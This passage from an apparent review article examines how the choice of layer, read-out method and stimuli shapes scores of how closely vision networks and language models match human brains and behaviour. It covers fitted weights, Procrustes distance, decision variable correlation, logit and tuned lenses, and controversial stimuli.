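Fitting the features of a random network improved the match slightly more than training the network did. This supports the retina argument that a good part of a fitted score can come from the fit. But training and fitting together gave 48%, far more than the 28% expected if their gains added up, so training does supply features that reweighting can use. Any study that fits weights should also run the same read-out on an untrained network, which takes little compute and shows how much of the score the read-out contributes.

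Before the fitting, 8 of the 36 pairs of trained networks differed by more than individual people do, and afterwards none did. Three of the nine networks then predicted the brain data about as well as one person's data predict another's. The set of 62 pictures is small, though, and a larger set might still separate the networks.

The read-out changed which layer seemed to match which brain area. Without weights for the dimensions within layers, the match to V1 peaked 59% of the way through the trained networks and the match to IT at 56%, so depth did not distinguish the two areas. With those weights, the peaks moved to 48% for V1 and 70% for IT, the order expected from the visual system. Choosing the layer and the read-out is therefore a single decision, because a layer chosen with one read-out may be wrong for another.

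### When the best-fitting network is the wrong one

If fitted networks all score alike, either they share the brain's features or the fitting has hidden their differences. Real data can't show which, because nobody knows the right answer. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (Avitan and Golan, 2025) uses simulated participants, for whom the right answer is known.

They took 20 vision networks and fitted a full table W for each one to 4.5 million human odd-one-out judgments. For pictures a, b and c, the fitted network gives the probability of choosing a as

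p(a) = exp(S_bc/T) / (exp(S_ab/T) + exp(S_ac/T) + exp(S_bc/T))

so a is the likely choice when b and c are similar. T controls how random the choices are. Avitan and Golan set it so that the simulated answers were as variable as human ones, which the majority of other people's answers predict 67.8% of the time.

Then they used one network at a time in place of the human to generate answers to a set of triplets. For each of the 20 networks, including the one that had generated the answers, they fitted W from scratch to those answers. If the method works, the network that generated the answers should predict new ones best.

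With a few thousand triplets for fitting, the method identified the right network less than 20% of the time, where guessing would give 5%. The rate was still below 50% with 100,000 triplets, which is typical of a small study of this kind, and below 80% with 4.2 million.

Avitan and Golan tested whether networks with more units scored higher because they had more weights to fit. Cutting every network to 500 dimensions didn't help. The more the fitting had changed a network's original pattern of similarities to make it resemble people, the more likely other networks were to predict its answers better than it could itself.

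The errors were also uneven across networks. A version of CLIP built on ResNet-50 won repeatedly on data that other networks had produced, while networks such as EfficientNet-B7 often lost on their own data. A win by CLIP on real human data is therefore weaker evidence than a win by a network that seldom wins by mistake. This matters for Muttenthaler and colleagues' finding that networks trained on captioned images lead after a linear transformation. When Avitan and Golan added ten more networks and used the method to identify only the type of training (supervised, unsupervised or image–text), it was right 73.7% of the time. The finding may still be correct, but the method is too unreliable for the winner's training to settle the matter.

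Restricting W improves identification but makes every network's predictions less accurate, and Avitan and Golan found no setting that avoids this trade-off. Their simulation is also a favourable case, because the true model was always among the candidates, which is never true with real people. On the other hand, they simulated only one behavioural task, and they say we can't infer from it how large the problem is for brain recordings.

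There is a middle way between a fixed rule and a free linear fit. The Procrustes distance lets the tester rotate one system's activations to match the other's, but not stretch them:

d(X, Y) = min over rotations T of ‖X − YT‖

after centring both tables and scaling them to the same size. Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, compared 19 vision networks with each other, using both measures of representation and measures of behaviour on 20 sets of images. The Procrustes distance clearly separated trained networks from untrained ones and was among the measures that best tracked behaviour. Free linear prediction tracked behaviour only moderately, and on one set of images that they display, it showed no visible separation between trained and untrained networks. Since a network with random weights can't recognise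 anything, a measure that misses that difference will miss subtler ones too.

### Correlating decisions

All the fitted methods so far test whether one system's activations can reproduce another's. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (Qian, Geisler and Wei, 2025) instead fits a read-out to each system separately to predict the correct answers, then tests whether the same pictures are easy or hard for both systems.

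Decision variable correlation (DVC) comes from signal detection theory, which describes a choice between two options as a comparison between an internal number, the decision variable, and a fixed criterion. For two categories such as cars and planes, Qian and colleagues find the direction w in a system's activations that best separates them. The decision variable for picture i is w·aᵢ, where aᵢ is the system's activations for that picture. It is far from the midpoint for an obvious car and close to it for an ambiguous one. DVC is the correlation between two systems' decision variables across pictures. Qian and colleagues compute it separately within each category, so two systems don't score higher merely because both can tell cars from planes.

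Noise in the recordings lowers any correlation, and Qian and colleagues correct for it by splitting each system's units into two halves:

DVC = r_cross / r_self

Here r_cross is the geometric mean of the correlations between halves of different systems, and r_self is the geometric mean of the correlations between the two halves of each system. If r_cross is 0.30 and the halves correlate at 0.6 in a monkey and 0.9 in a network, r_self is √(0.6 × 0.9) = 0.73 and the DVC is 0.30 / 0.73 = 0.41.

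The researchers used recordings from V4 and IT in two macaques that had viewed 3,200 pictures of objects in eight categories. The DVC between the monkeys was 0.57. The DVC between a monkey and a network averaged 0.29 across 43 networks trained on ImageNet and read at the penultimate layer. Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to have lower DVC with the monkeys (correlation −0.70). The average DVC was 0.24 for networks trained on larger datasets and 0.27 for networks trained to resist deliberately misleading images.

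The gap is large, but the benchmark of 0.57 comes from one pair of animals, and for IT alone the figure was only 0.41. The monkeys also had no task beyond looking, so nobody knows whether their brains use the direction that best separates cars from planes. And the penultimate layer may not be the best place to read from, as the EEG study of DINOv2 showed.

Qian and colleagues also found that the read-out had distorted some well-known results on error consistency, which measures whether two systems make mistakes on the same pictures. In the original benchmark, networks trained on 1,000 classes had to sort pictures into 16 broad ones, so the experimenters combined the probabilities of related classes. On outline drawings, this rule pushed many answers into the same few categories. Because the networks shared this bias, they made the same mistakes and appeared to agree with each other far more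 than people do. When Qian and colleagues used a trained linear classifier instead, the agreement between networks fell to a level consistent with their DVC results.

Error consistency has another limit, which comes from accuracy. If two observers' accuracies differ by d, then

κ ≤ (1 − d)² / (1 + d²)

so a gap of 30 percentage points caps κ at 0.45 and a gap of 50 points caps it at 0.20. A network that is much worse than people on distorted pictures can't have high error consistency with them, even if it finds the same pictures hard. The DVC avoids both problems, because moving the criterion changes the answers but leaves the decision variable alone.

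### Asking in words

Vision–language models take a picture and a question and answer in text, so a tester can question them much as an experimenter questions a person, without choosing a layer or training a classifier. Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025), in *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, measured the contrast sensitivity function (CSF) of eight such models this way. They object that a distance imposes an arbitrary measure on the activations, and that a trained classifier's results reflect both the model's perception and the classifier's own performance.

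They showed each model patches of noise filtered to one spatial frequency, at 160 levels of contrast, and asked questions such as "Is there a visible pattern on the image?" For each frequency they fitted a curve to the share of yes answers at contrast c,

P(c) = 1 − exp(−(c/α)^β)

where α sets the position of the curve and β its steepness. The threshold is the contrast at which P is one half, which works out as α(ln 2)^(1/β), and the sensitivity is its inverse. With α = 0.02 and β = 2, the threshold is 0.0167 and the sensitivity 60.

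| Model | Correlation with the human CSF | Error (root mean square) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 0.86 | 131.6 |
| InternVL2.5 8B | 0.84 | 131.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 0.54 | 109.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 0.31 | 130.6 |

The models whose curves are shaped most like the human curve have the largest errors in scale, and none of the eight models matched people in both shape and scale. Seven of the eight errors lie between 125 and 132, although the shapes differ widely. Most of the models are probably so much less sensitive than people that the error mainly reflects the height of the human curve.

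The procedure has two weaknesses that a human experiment would try to avoid. Answers to a yes/no question depend on willingness to say yes as well as on sensitivity, a problem that a forced choice between two images largely avoids. The fitted curve also passes through zero at zero contrast, so it cannot account for a model that reports patterns in blank images. The contrast steps are about 0.005 wide, and human thresholds at the frequencies people see best can be smaller than that, so a model with human-level sensitivity would be hard to measure.

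Hernández-Cámara and colleagues worded each question in 25 ways and found that some models, especially the InternVL2.5 family, often changed their answers, while LLaVA-1.5 was more stable. But some of the wordings aren't equivalent. One asks whether there is "a noise" on the image and another whether there is "a composition", and a person looking at filtered noise might well answer yes to the first and no to the second. Stable answers don't prove perception either, since a model that always says yes is perfectly stable.

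The measured curves seem to reflect something in the models' vision. In two InternVL3 models, adding noise to photographs or removing detail harmed classification most at the frequencies where measured sensitivity was highest, even though every change altered the pixels by the same amount overall. A curve that came only from the models' language patterns would not predict that.

For similarity, asking models for ratings has worked better than measuring distances between activations. In *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025) asked vision–language models to rate the similarity of every pair among 360 photographs of rocks on a scale from 1 to 9. For image encoders such as CLIP, and for networks trained only to classify images, they computed Euclidean distances. The ratings from the vision–language models matched human ratings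 best, followed by CLIP-type encoders and then classifiers. However, both the model and the read-out differed in this comparison. Using both read-outs on the same vision–language model would show how much of the advantage comes from asking for ratings.

Sanders and colleagues also found that GPT-4o's ratings clustered towards the low end of the scale, and that a prompt encouraging middling answers spread them out. The two sets of ratings still correlated at 0.92, and an analysis that used only the order of the ratings gave nearly the same result for both. Comparing ranks therefore protects a verbal test from changes in how a model uses the scale, but not from changes in how it understands the question. Language models raise a similar problem because their word probabilities can disagree with their answers.

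### As close as one brain is to another

Every read-out gives a score, and the tester still has to decide how high it must be for the network to count as human-like. Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025) propose in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* that a model should match a brain as well as one brain matches another. They want this standard applied to internal activity as well as behaviour, because two systems can behave identically for different reasons.

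The test works with any measure M of the distance between two systems. The researcher computes M between every pair of animals or people, then between the model and each animal or person. The model passes if a statistical test finds no difference between the two sets of distances and the model's distances are not systematically larger than those between brains. Both sets need the same correction for noise.

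A model can more easily meet the requirement of no significant difference when there is less data. Two monkeys give one distance between brains and two between the model and a brain, and no rank-based test on three numbers can reach the usual 5% level. The model can then fail only on the comparison of the averages. Storrs and colleagues applied a stricter test by asking whether the differences were demonstrably as small as those between people, so scarce data count against a claim of equivalence.

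The verdict also depends on M, and Feather and colleagues accept that each choice of M defines a different test. They report that networks predict IT in a classic set of macaque recordings about 90% as well as one animal predicts another, and conclude that researchers should move on to other benchmarks. Qian and colleagues used the same recordings with DVC, and their networks reached about half of the monkey–monkey figure. The networks differed, and Qian and colleagues pooled V4 with IT, but the main difference is that the first result comes from a fitted linear prediction of neurons and the second from a correlation of decisions. Whether researchers can still learn about networks from these recordings therefore depends on the read-out.

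Comparing brains with each other also helps to decide how much fitting to allow. Two monkeys don't have matching neurons, so a comparison that allows no fitting may fail to show that their brains are alike, and it would be unfair to hold a network to that standard. Feather and colleagues recommend the "sharpest" class of transformations that suits the question, meaning the one that separates models most stringently. A tester can look for it before scoring any network by starting with a fixed distance and allowing more fitting only until one brain's responses predict another's well. This requires recordings of several individuals viewing the same pictures, but many published datasets include only two or three.

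## The same choices in language models

Human-likeness also depends on the layer and the read-out in networks that process text. A language model is a network that has learned to predict how a text continues. It processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Most language models are transformers with six to several dozen layers. Researchers often compare them with people using reading times, because they can record how long a person spends on each word and use a model's predictions to estimate that time.

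### Surprisal

The quantity that links predictions to reading times is surprisal,

s(w) = −log₂ p(w | context)

where p is the probability that the model gives the word w after the text before it. Suppose a model has processed "The archer released the" and gives "arrow" a probability of 1/2 and "interview" a probability of 1/1,024. Their surprisals are 1 bit and 10 bits. According to surprisal theory, which John Hale and Roger Levy developed in the 2000s, the time a word takes rises in a straight line with its surprisal. If a fully predictable word took 200 milliseconds and each bit added 4 (both figures are invented), a reader would spend 204 milliseconds on "arrow" and 240 on "interview".

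People also read long words and rare words slowly, whatever the context. Testers therefore fit a regression such as

time(w) = β₀ + β₁·length(w) + β₂·frequency(w) + β₃·s(w)

and then fit it again without the last term. The log-likelihood measures how well each regression accounts for the recorded times. The gain from including surprisal, written ΔLL, is the model's score. A difficult word often slows people down on the next one too, so many studies add the properties of the preceding words. The regression fits only one or a few weights for surprisal, which leaves it little room to create a match by itself.

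### Why larger models seemed less human

Studies of earlier and smaller networks had mostly found that better language models predicted reading times better. Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, found the reverse. They tested 17 transformers from three families (GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT), with 124 million to 66 billion weights, on reading times from two datasets. In one, 181 people read ten stories, pressing a button to reveal each word (self-paced reading). In the other, ten people had their eye movements tracked while they read 67 newspaper editorials. In every family, each step up in size made the fit worse.

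The larger models assigned nouns, adjectives and especially names too high a probability to match human reading. A model trained on thousands of articles about a politician gives the surname a high probability, while many readers pause at it.

Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best*, also reported an effect of training data: most models predict reading times best after about two billion training tokens and less well after that. Oh, Yue and Schuler (2024), in *Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation of Large Language Models' Size*, traced both this decline and the worse fit of larger models to rare words. They sorted the words of four reading datasets into five groups by frequency, and in every dataset the fit worsened most sharply with model size for the rarest group.

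They also followed the Pythia models through training, using saved copies that the developers had published. The best fit came at around 1,000 steps, or about 2.1 billion tokens, since each step covers 1,024 passages of 2,048 tokens. Up to that point, models of different sizes gave similar surprisals. From step 2,000 onwards, the larger ones predicted rare words increasingly well. Part of their advantage comes from distant context. When Oh and colleagues cut the context to the last 49, 24 or 9 tokens, the surprisal of rare words rose more in the larger models.

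Size, data and word frequency therefore interact, much as architecture and task did in the small autoencoders. But all these surprisals were computed from the last layer.

### Reading a word's probability from an inner layer

Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, computed surprisal at every layer. Their simplest tool was the logit lens, which a blogger writing as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. A language model normally converts activations into word probabilities only after its last layer. However, each layer of a transformer adds its result to a running list of numbers whose length never changes, so a tester can apply the same conversion to the list after any layer:

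1. Feed the context to the model and record the list h after the chosen layer, at the last token of the context.
2. Apply the model's final normalisation, which rescales h as the model would before its output step.
3. Multiply the result by the unembedding matrix, a table that holds a list of weights for every token in the vocabulary. This gives each token v a score z_v.
4. Turn the scores into probabilities with p(v) = exp(z_v) / Σ exp(z_u), where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary.
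5. Take minus the logarithm of the probability of the word that actually follows. If the word has several tokens, do this for each in turn and add the surprisals.

In an invented example that leaves out the normalisation, a model has a vocabulary of three words and two activations. The activation vector h is (1, 0) after an inner layer and (2, 1) after the last layer.

| Word | Weights | Inner score | Inner probability | Last score | Last probability |
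| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| arrow | (1, 1) | 1 | 0.42 | 3 | 0.72 |
| bird | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.42 | 2 | 0.27 |
| interview | (0, −1) | 0 | 0.16 | −1 | 0.01 |

At the inner layer, no word has been ruled out yet, and "arrow" and "bird" are equally likely. The surprisal of "interview" is 2.7 bits at that layer and 6.2 bits at the final layer, so the two layers predict quite different pause lengths for a reader.

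The unembedding matrix was trained to read the last layer, so it may not give sensible probabilities at earlier ones. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that in OPT 125M, the smallest OPT model, the logit lens often returns the input token as its top prediction in more than half the layers. The tuned lens addresses this by giving each layer its own linear transformation, trained to bring the layer's predictions close to those of the last layer. The training uses ordinary text and no data from human readers, so it can't fit a layer's predictions to readers' behavior.

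*PatchLens* (2026) explains that even a good lens shows only what information a layer contains, which may not be what the model will say or what it uses internally.

### What the inner layers changed

Kuribayashi and colleagues tested 21 models from the GPT-2, OPT and Pythia families, with 14 million to 66 billion weights and 6 to 64 layers. They used the tuned lens on the 14 models that had one available. The human data came from self-paced reading, gaze duration (how long the eyes first stay on a word), the Maze task (in which people choose the plausible next word from two) and the N400 (a brain potential that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word appears).

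The table shows ΔLL for three depth ranges, multiplied by 1,000 and averaged over the models. Every row except the last uses the logit lens.

| Text and measure | First fifth of layers | Middle fifth | Last fifth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Natural Stories, self-paced reading | 23.6 | 21.2 | 7.1 |
| Dundee newspaper texts, gaze duration | 16.5 | 17.4 | 10.4 |
| Natural Stories, Maze | 1.6 | 8.2 | 31.8 |
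| Filler sentences, Maze | 4.7 | 7.5 | 83.2 |
| UCL sentences, N400 | 57.5 | 14.0 | 32.3 |
| UCL sentences, N400, tuned lens | 11.3 | 16.2 | 37.1 |

The first two rows use the two texts on which Oh and Schuler found that larger models fit human data worse, and the last layers give the worst fit. When each model was read at its best layer, larger models fitted human data as well as or better than smaller ones, on average across the datasets. The main exception was the Maze task on Natural Stories, where larger models still did worse. Oh and Schuler's result holds for the last layer, but it doesn't show that large models lack human-like predictions.

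No single layer fitted all the data best. Early layers mostly fitted gaze durations and self-paced reading times best, while late layers fitted Maze times and many of the N400 recordings best. Kuribayashi and colleagues suggest that fast human responses reflect early stages of processing. On the filler sentences, however, late layers also fitted gaze durations best. For the N400 on the UCL sentences, the best layers were the first fifth under the logit lens and the last fifth under the tuned lens. As in the fMRI study by Storrs and colleagues, changing the read-out changed which layer seemed to match.

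Early layers may do well because they make less use of context, as people with limited working memory do. Their surprisals correlate more strongly with those of a bigram model, which predicts each word from only the previous one. The inner layers' advantage was also greatest for long and infrequent words, which agrees with Oh and colleagues' explanation. But the regression included word length and frequency but not bigram surprisal, so a bigram model might supply some of the same information.

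The result is also less clear outside English. In gaze data from 13 languages, an earlier layer fitted better than the last one in 85% of cases, but the best layers were deeper than in English, and larger models still fitted worse in several languages.

### Do more layers favour large models?

Kuribayashi and colleagues picked the best layer for each dataset and scored it on the same data. The largest model in the comparison has 64 layers to choose from and the smallest has only six, so selection bias probably favours the larger models.

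The strongest defence of these results is the number of inner layers that do well. In models with a billion or more weights, typically about 80% of the inner layers beat the best last-layer score of any model in the family, which is too many to be explained by a few lucky layers. The share was only around 40% for several Pythia models under the tuned lens, and with the logit lens no layer of the 1-billion-weight Pythia model beat the best last-layer score on the Dundee texts. Because the test compares inner layers with last layers, it shows that the last layer is a poor choice, but not that large models beat small ones when both are read from inner layers.

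Riccio and Maturo (2026), in *The Depth of a Prediction*, avoided the selection problem by choosing the layer on the training portion of the data and scoring it on the rest. They used ten models and eight English reading datasets with 81,957 analysed words. They confirmed that the gain from last-layer surprisal shrinks with model size in 18 of 24 combinations of model family and dataset. However, they used the chosen layer only as a control for another measure. Repeating Kuribayashi and colleagues' comparison of model sizes with this procedure would be a better test of whether large models are more human-like inside.

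The other measure uses every layer at once. Resolution depth, D, is the average depth at which a word's surprisal changes,

D = Σ vᵢ·|sᵢ − sᵢ₋₁| / Σ |sᵢ − sᵢ₋₁|

where sᵢ is the surprisal after layer i and vᵢ is the relative depth halfway between layers i − 1 and i. Suppose a model has four layers, and the surprisal of one word runs 10, 4, 3, 2, 2 from the input to the output while that of another runs 10, 10, 9, 8, 2. Both end at 2, but D is 0.22 for the first word and 0.78 for the second. Riccio and Maturo found that people read late-resolving words, and the words after them, more slowly than equally surprising words.

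Adding D improved predictions only about 2% as much as last-layer surprisal did, and when they treated the eight datasets as a sample of possible ones, the average gain from D was not distinguishable from zero. The gain vanished when they shuffled the layers, which suggests that the order carries some information. They also warn that, according to a later version of the tuned-lens paper, the released tuned lenses, which both studies used, are badly undertrained.

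Reducing a layer to one number may lose too much information. *Probing for Reading Times* (Tsipidi, Kiegeland and colleagues, 2026) predicted reading times from a layer's full activations, up to 2,048 numbers per word, in English, Greek, Hebrew, Russian and Turkish. In English, early layers predicted first-fixation and gaze durations better than surprisal did, but surprisal was better for total reading time, which includes later returns to a word. The best predictor varied strongly with language and measure. A regression with 2,048 inputs is a fitted read-out and carries the risks of one. Riccio and Maturo cite work in which untrained networks of the same size reproduced much of the fit of such predictors.

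The choice of text can reverse the pattern. According to *Reader Proficiency Shapes Layer-wise Surprisal Profiles* (2026), a later study by Kuribayashi and colleagues found that early layers fit natural reading better, while deeper layers better capture the difficulty of sentences with challenging syntax, such as "The horse raced past the barn fell", where readers have to revise their first interpretation. A layer chosen on newspaper articles may therefore be the wrong one for a test of grammar.

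### Probabilities or answers

A tester can also ask a language model a question, which is called prompting. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) compares prompting with reading the model's probabilities directly. To test whether a model matches plural verbs to plural subjects, the direct method gives it "The keys to the cabinet" and compares the probabilities of "are" and "is" as the next word. The prompting method puts the same words inside a question about which word is most likely to come next. If a model could report its own probabilities perfectly, both methods would give the same result.

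Hu and Levy tested three Flan-T5 models and three GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models on four tasks: predicting the last word of a sentence, choosing the more plausible of two words, judging a sentence by itself, and choosing the better of two sentences. Reading the model's word probabilities directly nearly always worked better than prompting it with a question. The less a prompt resembled next-word prediction, the more weakly its results correlated with the direct ones. Hu and Levy conclude that a wrong answer to a prompt is not good evidence that the model lacks the knowledge. They tried only three kinds of prompt and included no worked examples, which might have helped.

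The results are partly different for newer and larger models. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion weights on 1,048 pairs of one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence. Prompting was less accurate than comparing the probabilities of the two sentences in models below 70 billion weights, but more accurate in models of 70 billion or more.

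The two methods still disagreed often, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.25. If each method picks the right sentence in 90% of pairs, that kappa means they agree on 86.5% of pairs, compared with 82% if their errors were unrelated. So even when both methods are accurate, they make mostly different mistakes, and either one could match human mistakes more closely.

Song and colleagues also tested whether a model's answers report on its own probabilities. If they do, model A's answers should predict A's probabilities better than they predict the probabilities of a near-identical model B, such as one trained from different random starting weights. They found no such advantage. The answers show knowledge of grammar, but a tester can't treat them as a report of the probabilities the model uses to produce text.

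Some questions can't be answered by reading a model's probabilities directly. In "John scolded Bill. He", the model gives "He" the same probability whether it refers to John or Bill. *Leveraging Human Production-Interpretation Asymmetries to Test LLM Cognitive Plausibility* (2025) therefore argues that only prompting can show which reading the model prefers. *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, in nearly all the models it covers, prompting was also more accurate than probabilities on scalar inferences, such as concluding from "some students passed" that not all did. This is probably because a sentence's probability reflects how often people would write it, not what a listener would infer from it.

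A sentence can also be grammatical but very improbable. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026), which uses sentences damaged by inserting, deleting or shuffling words, suggests that a model's inner activations may encode grammaticality separately from probability. If so, an inner layer might be a better place than the model's probabilities or answers to test whether it distinguishes grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

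Linguists disagree about which read-out makes the fairer comparison with people. Human judgments of grammar are themselves answers to questions, so some argue that models should face the same questions. Others object that answering takes skills beyond grammar, which experimenters can assume in adults but not in a small model. Probabilities are the more natural choice for comparisons with reading times, because readers don't report how predictable each word was. With closed models, the developer may decide which read-out testers can use. Two days before a conference accepted Hu and Levy's paper, OpenAI stopped letting users obtain the probability of any chosen token from one of its models. An outside tester who has neither the weights nor the probabilities can only ask the model questions.

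## Choosing stimuli that do not favour one network's training

A score can mislead even when the layer and read-out are well chosen, because it also depends on the stimuli. Most tests use ordinary photographs, which may favour networks trained on photographs, a possibility Raugel and colleagues raised about their own results. Many properties also vary together in photographs. For example, cats and dogs are alike in shape, colour and texture, and ships differ from both in all three. A network that responds only to texture can therefore produce nearly the same table of distances as a person who judges by shape, and RSA compares only these tables.

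### The mimic effect

Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) call this the mimic effect in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*. They demonstrated it with systems they had built, so they knew how the systems worked.

Their simplest case uses points on a plane. One system judges how similar two points are by the distance between them, and the other by the angle between them as seen from the origin. In the first dataset, half the points lie around (1, 8) and half around (8, 1). In the second, they lie around (1, 1) and (8, 8). The two centres are 9.9 units apart in both datasets, but they are about 76 degrees apart in the first and in the same direction in the second. On the first dataset, both systems separate the two clusters and their similarity tables correlate strongly. On the second, only the system that uses distance separates them,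 and the correlation is low. Only the points changed, so whether the two systems appear similar depends on which points the tester picks.

The same group then produced the effect with a real network and real brain recordings.

1. They took recordings from IT in two macaques that had viewed 3,200 pictures in eight categories, such as faces, cars and fruits, and computed how far apart the responses to each pair of categories were.
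2. A program searched for eight positions in the picture frame, one per category, whose distances from each other ranked in nearly the same order as the monkeys' distances (a correlation above 0.90). If the monkeys responded similarly to cars and planes, the car position and the plane position were close together.
3. They put a white patch of 5 by 5 pixels at the matching position in every picture.
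4. They trained VGG-16 from random weights to name the category, using 2,432 of the marked pictures. The network learned to rely on the patch alone. Without the patches, its accuracy was around chance.
5. They gave the network all 3,200 marked pictures, computed how far apart the categories were in its last convolutional layer, and compared these distances with the monkeys', using RSA.

The patch network scored as high as a VGG-16 that was trained on ImageNet and then on the unmarked pictures. So a network that only locates a white square can look as monkey-like as one that recognises objects. The score fell significantly when the researchers put the patches in positions unrelated to the monkeys' distances, or in positions that reversed the order of those distances.

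The researchers placed the patches to fit the monkeys' data, and such a fit would be unlikely to arise by accident. Their next experiment partly answers this objection. They marked 910 pictures of bodies, faces and inanimate objects, placing the marks by hand without consulting any brain data. Marks for living things were close together, and so were marks for faces. The resulting network matched human IT as well as a normally trained one did, whereas randomly placed marks gave a significantly lower score. Any feature that follows the hierarchy of categories could therefore produce a high score, and colour and texture in photographs probably follow it to some extent.

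The experiments don't show that published scores arose this way, as Dujmović and colleagues acknowledge. The comparison is also a little unfair to RSA, because the networks received marked pictures and the monkeys and people had seen unmarked ones. When the networks also received unmarked pictures, their scores were low, so RSA revealed the difference once the marks were gone. But in real photographs nobody knows which feature to remove. Holding back some stimuli guards against choosing a layer that scores well by luck, but it doesn't help here because the held-back pictures contain the same confound.

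RSA can also understate how alike two networks are. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) shows that two deep linear networks, whose layers only multiply and add, can compute exactly the same function while the RSA score between them fluctuates unpredictably, because many different inner representations can produce that function. The score follows the function only when further constraints leave a single possible pattern of similarities. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes a related problem in small trained networks, where RSA may mostly reflect whichever feature drives the activations more strongly.

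### Which vowels to compare

The choice of categories can matter as much as what is in each picture. Measuring how much requires a case where the right answer is known, so Khaous and Wisniewski used vowels, whose correct distances follow from their acoustics. They scored 27 representations in 15 languages on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The typical pre-trained audio network scored 0.90, the standard acoustic descriptions 0.85, untrained networks 0.50 and a network trained only on images 0.33. The pre-trained networks therefore have a real but small advantage over the acoustic descriptions.

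The researchers' English data has 28 vowel categories, so a tester could compare many sets of vowels. The researchers drew 500 random sets of each size and computed the gap between the speech network HuBERT Large and a standard acoustic description.

| Vowels compared | Average gap | Standard deviation of the gap between sets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.055 | 0.144 |
| 7 | 0.054 | 0.082 |
| 12 | 0.059 | 0.047 |
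| 15 | 0.058 | 0.037 |
| 20 | 0.058 | 0.023 |

The average gap barely changes with the number of vowels, but the measured gap depends heavily on which vowels are chosen. Two testers who each pick five vowels will report gaps that differ by 0.146 on average, while the effect they are trying to measure is only 0.0545. If the gaps follow a bell curve, about a third of the five-vowel sets would put the acoustic description ahead of the network.

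Five vowels give only ten distances, and each vowel affects four of them, so one badly placed vowel can change the whole order. With 20 vowels there are 190 distances, and each vowel affects a tenth of them. But the smaller spread for large sets is partly an artefact, because any two sets of 20 drawn from 28 share at least 12 vowels.

Random sets might include choices that no phonetician would make. Limiting the draws to sets spread out about as much as real languages' vowels reduced the standard deviation at five vowels from 0.144 to 0.113, which is still twice the effect. Merging the 28 English vowels into 12 raised every score on average, but the six weakest representations gained 0.12 and the six strongest only 0.03. Coarse categories therefore favour weak networks, and a test that averages over broad classes of objects may do the same.

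By comparison, the choice of similarity measure mattered little. RSA, the Procrustes distance and a third measure ranked the 27 representations almost identically, although their rankings agreed less when only the trained representations were included.

The result about sets comes only from sounds in English, the one language in the sample with so many vowels. The only finding that Khaous and Wisniewski repeated with images, using dSprites, was the one about choosing layers. The experiment also includes no human judgments, so the size of the effect could be quite different in a test of human-likeness. Still, a tester can easily list the categories, repeat the analysis on many subsets and report how much the result varies. This is most important for small collections, such as the 62 pictures that Storrs and colleagues used.

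### Stimuli on which the networks disagree

If several networks give the same distances for ordinary pictures, the tester can create pictures for which the distances differ. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte introduced such pictures, called controversial stimuli, in 2020. They adjusted images until different networks classified them differently, then asked people what they saw. On handwritten digits and small photographs of objects, networks that modelled the distribution of images predicted people's answers better than those that had only learned to map images to labels, but no network explained the answers fully.

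Guo, Schütt and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives*, applied the idea to faces. Their six networks all use the VGG-16 architecture but differ in task and training images. Two identify people and two reconstruct their input. In each pair, one network was trained on photographs and the other on synthetic faces. The fifth does inverse rendering, which means estimating the settings that produced a synthetic face, such as its shape, pose and lighting. The sixth classifies objects in ImageNet photographs.

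To make a set of face pairs, the researchers let one network play the part of the human participant. They had trained a second copy of it from different random weights, so they could ask how well this copy predicts the first network's judgments (r_same) and how well the best of the other networks does (r_rival). The usefulness of the set is

u = −exp(−10 · (r_same − r_rival))

averaged over all the networks and their layers. If the copy reaches 0.9 and the best rival 0.2, u is about −0.001, almost the maximum of 0. If the rival reaches 0.8, u is −0.37, and if the rival is ahead by 0.1, u is −2.7. The formula therefore puts most weight on cases where a test would identify the wrong network. A program gradually altered the faces to raise u, with a constraint that kept them looking like faces.

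The 864 participants each arranged sets of six face pairs by how different the two faces in a pair looked. With random pairs of front-facing synthetic faces, no two of the six networks differed significantly in how well they predicted these judgements. With controversial pairs, the two networks trained to identify or reconstruct synthetic faces predicted the judgements less well than the other four. When the faces were turned, the inverse-rendering network's lead over the network that reconstructed synthetic faces was 0.07 with random pairs and 0.31 with controversial pairs, measured as a difference between transformed correlations.

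However, controversial stimuli did not remove the advantage networks have on images like those they were trained on. The inverse-rendering network was trained on faces from the same generator that made the synthetic stimuli, and it was among the best on those. On photorealistic faces, the network trained to identify people in photographs did best overall. Guo and colleagues accept that similarity between training and test images may explain some of these differences, but it can't explain all of them, because training on photographs gave better results than training on synthetic faces even when the test faces were synthetic and front-facing.

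The method is also limited to distinguishing between the networks on the tester's list, which may not include a better model of human vision. In this study, every network was well below the noise ceiling, and the gap was wider for controversial pairs.

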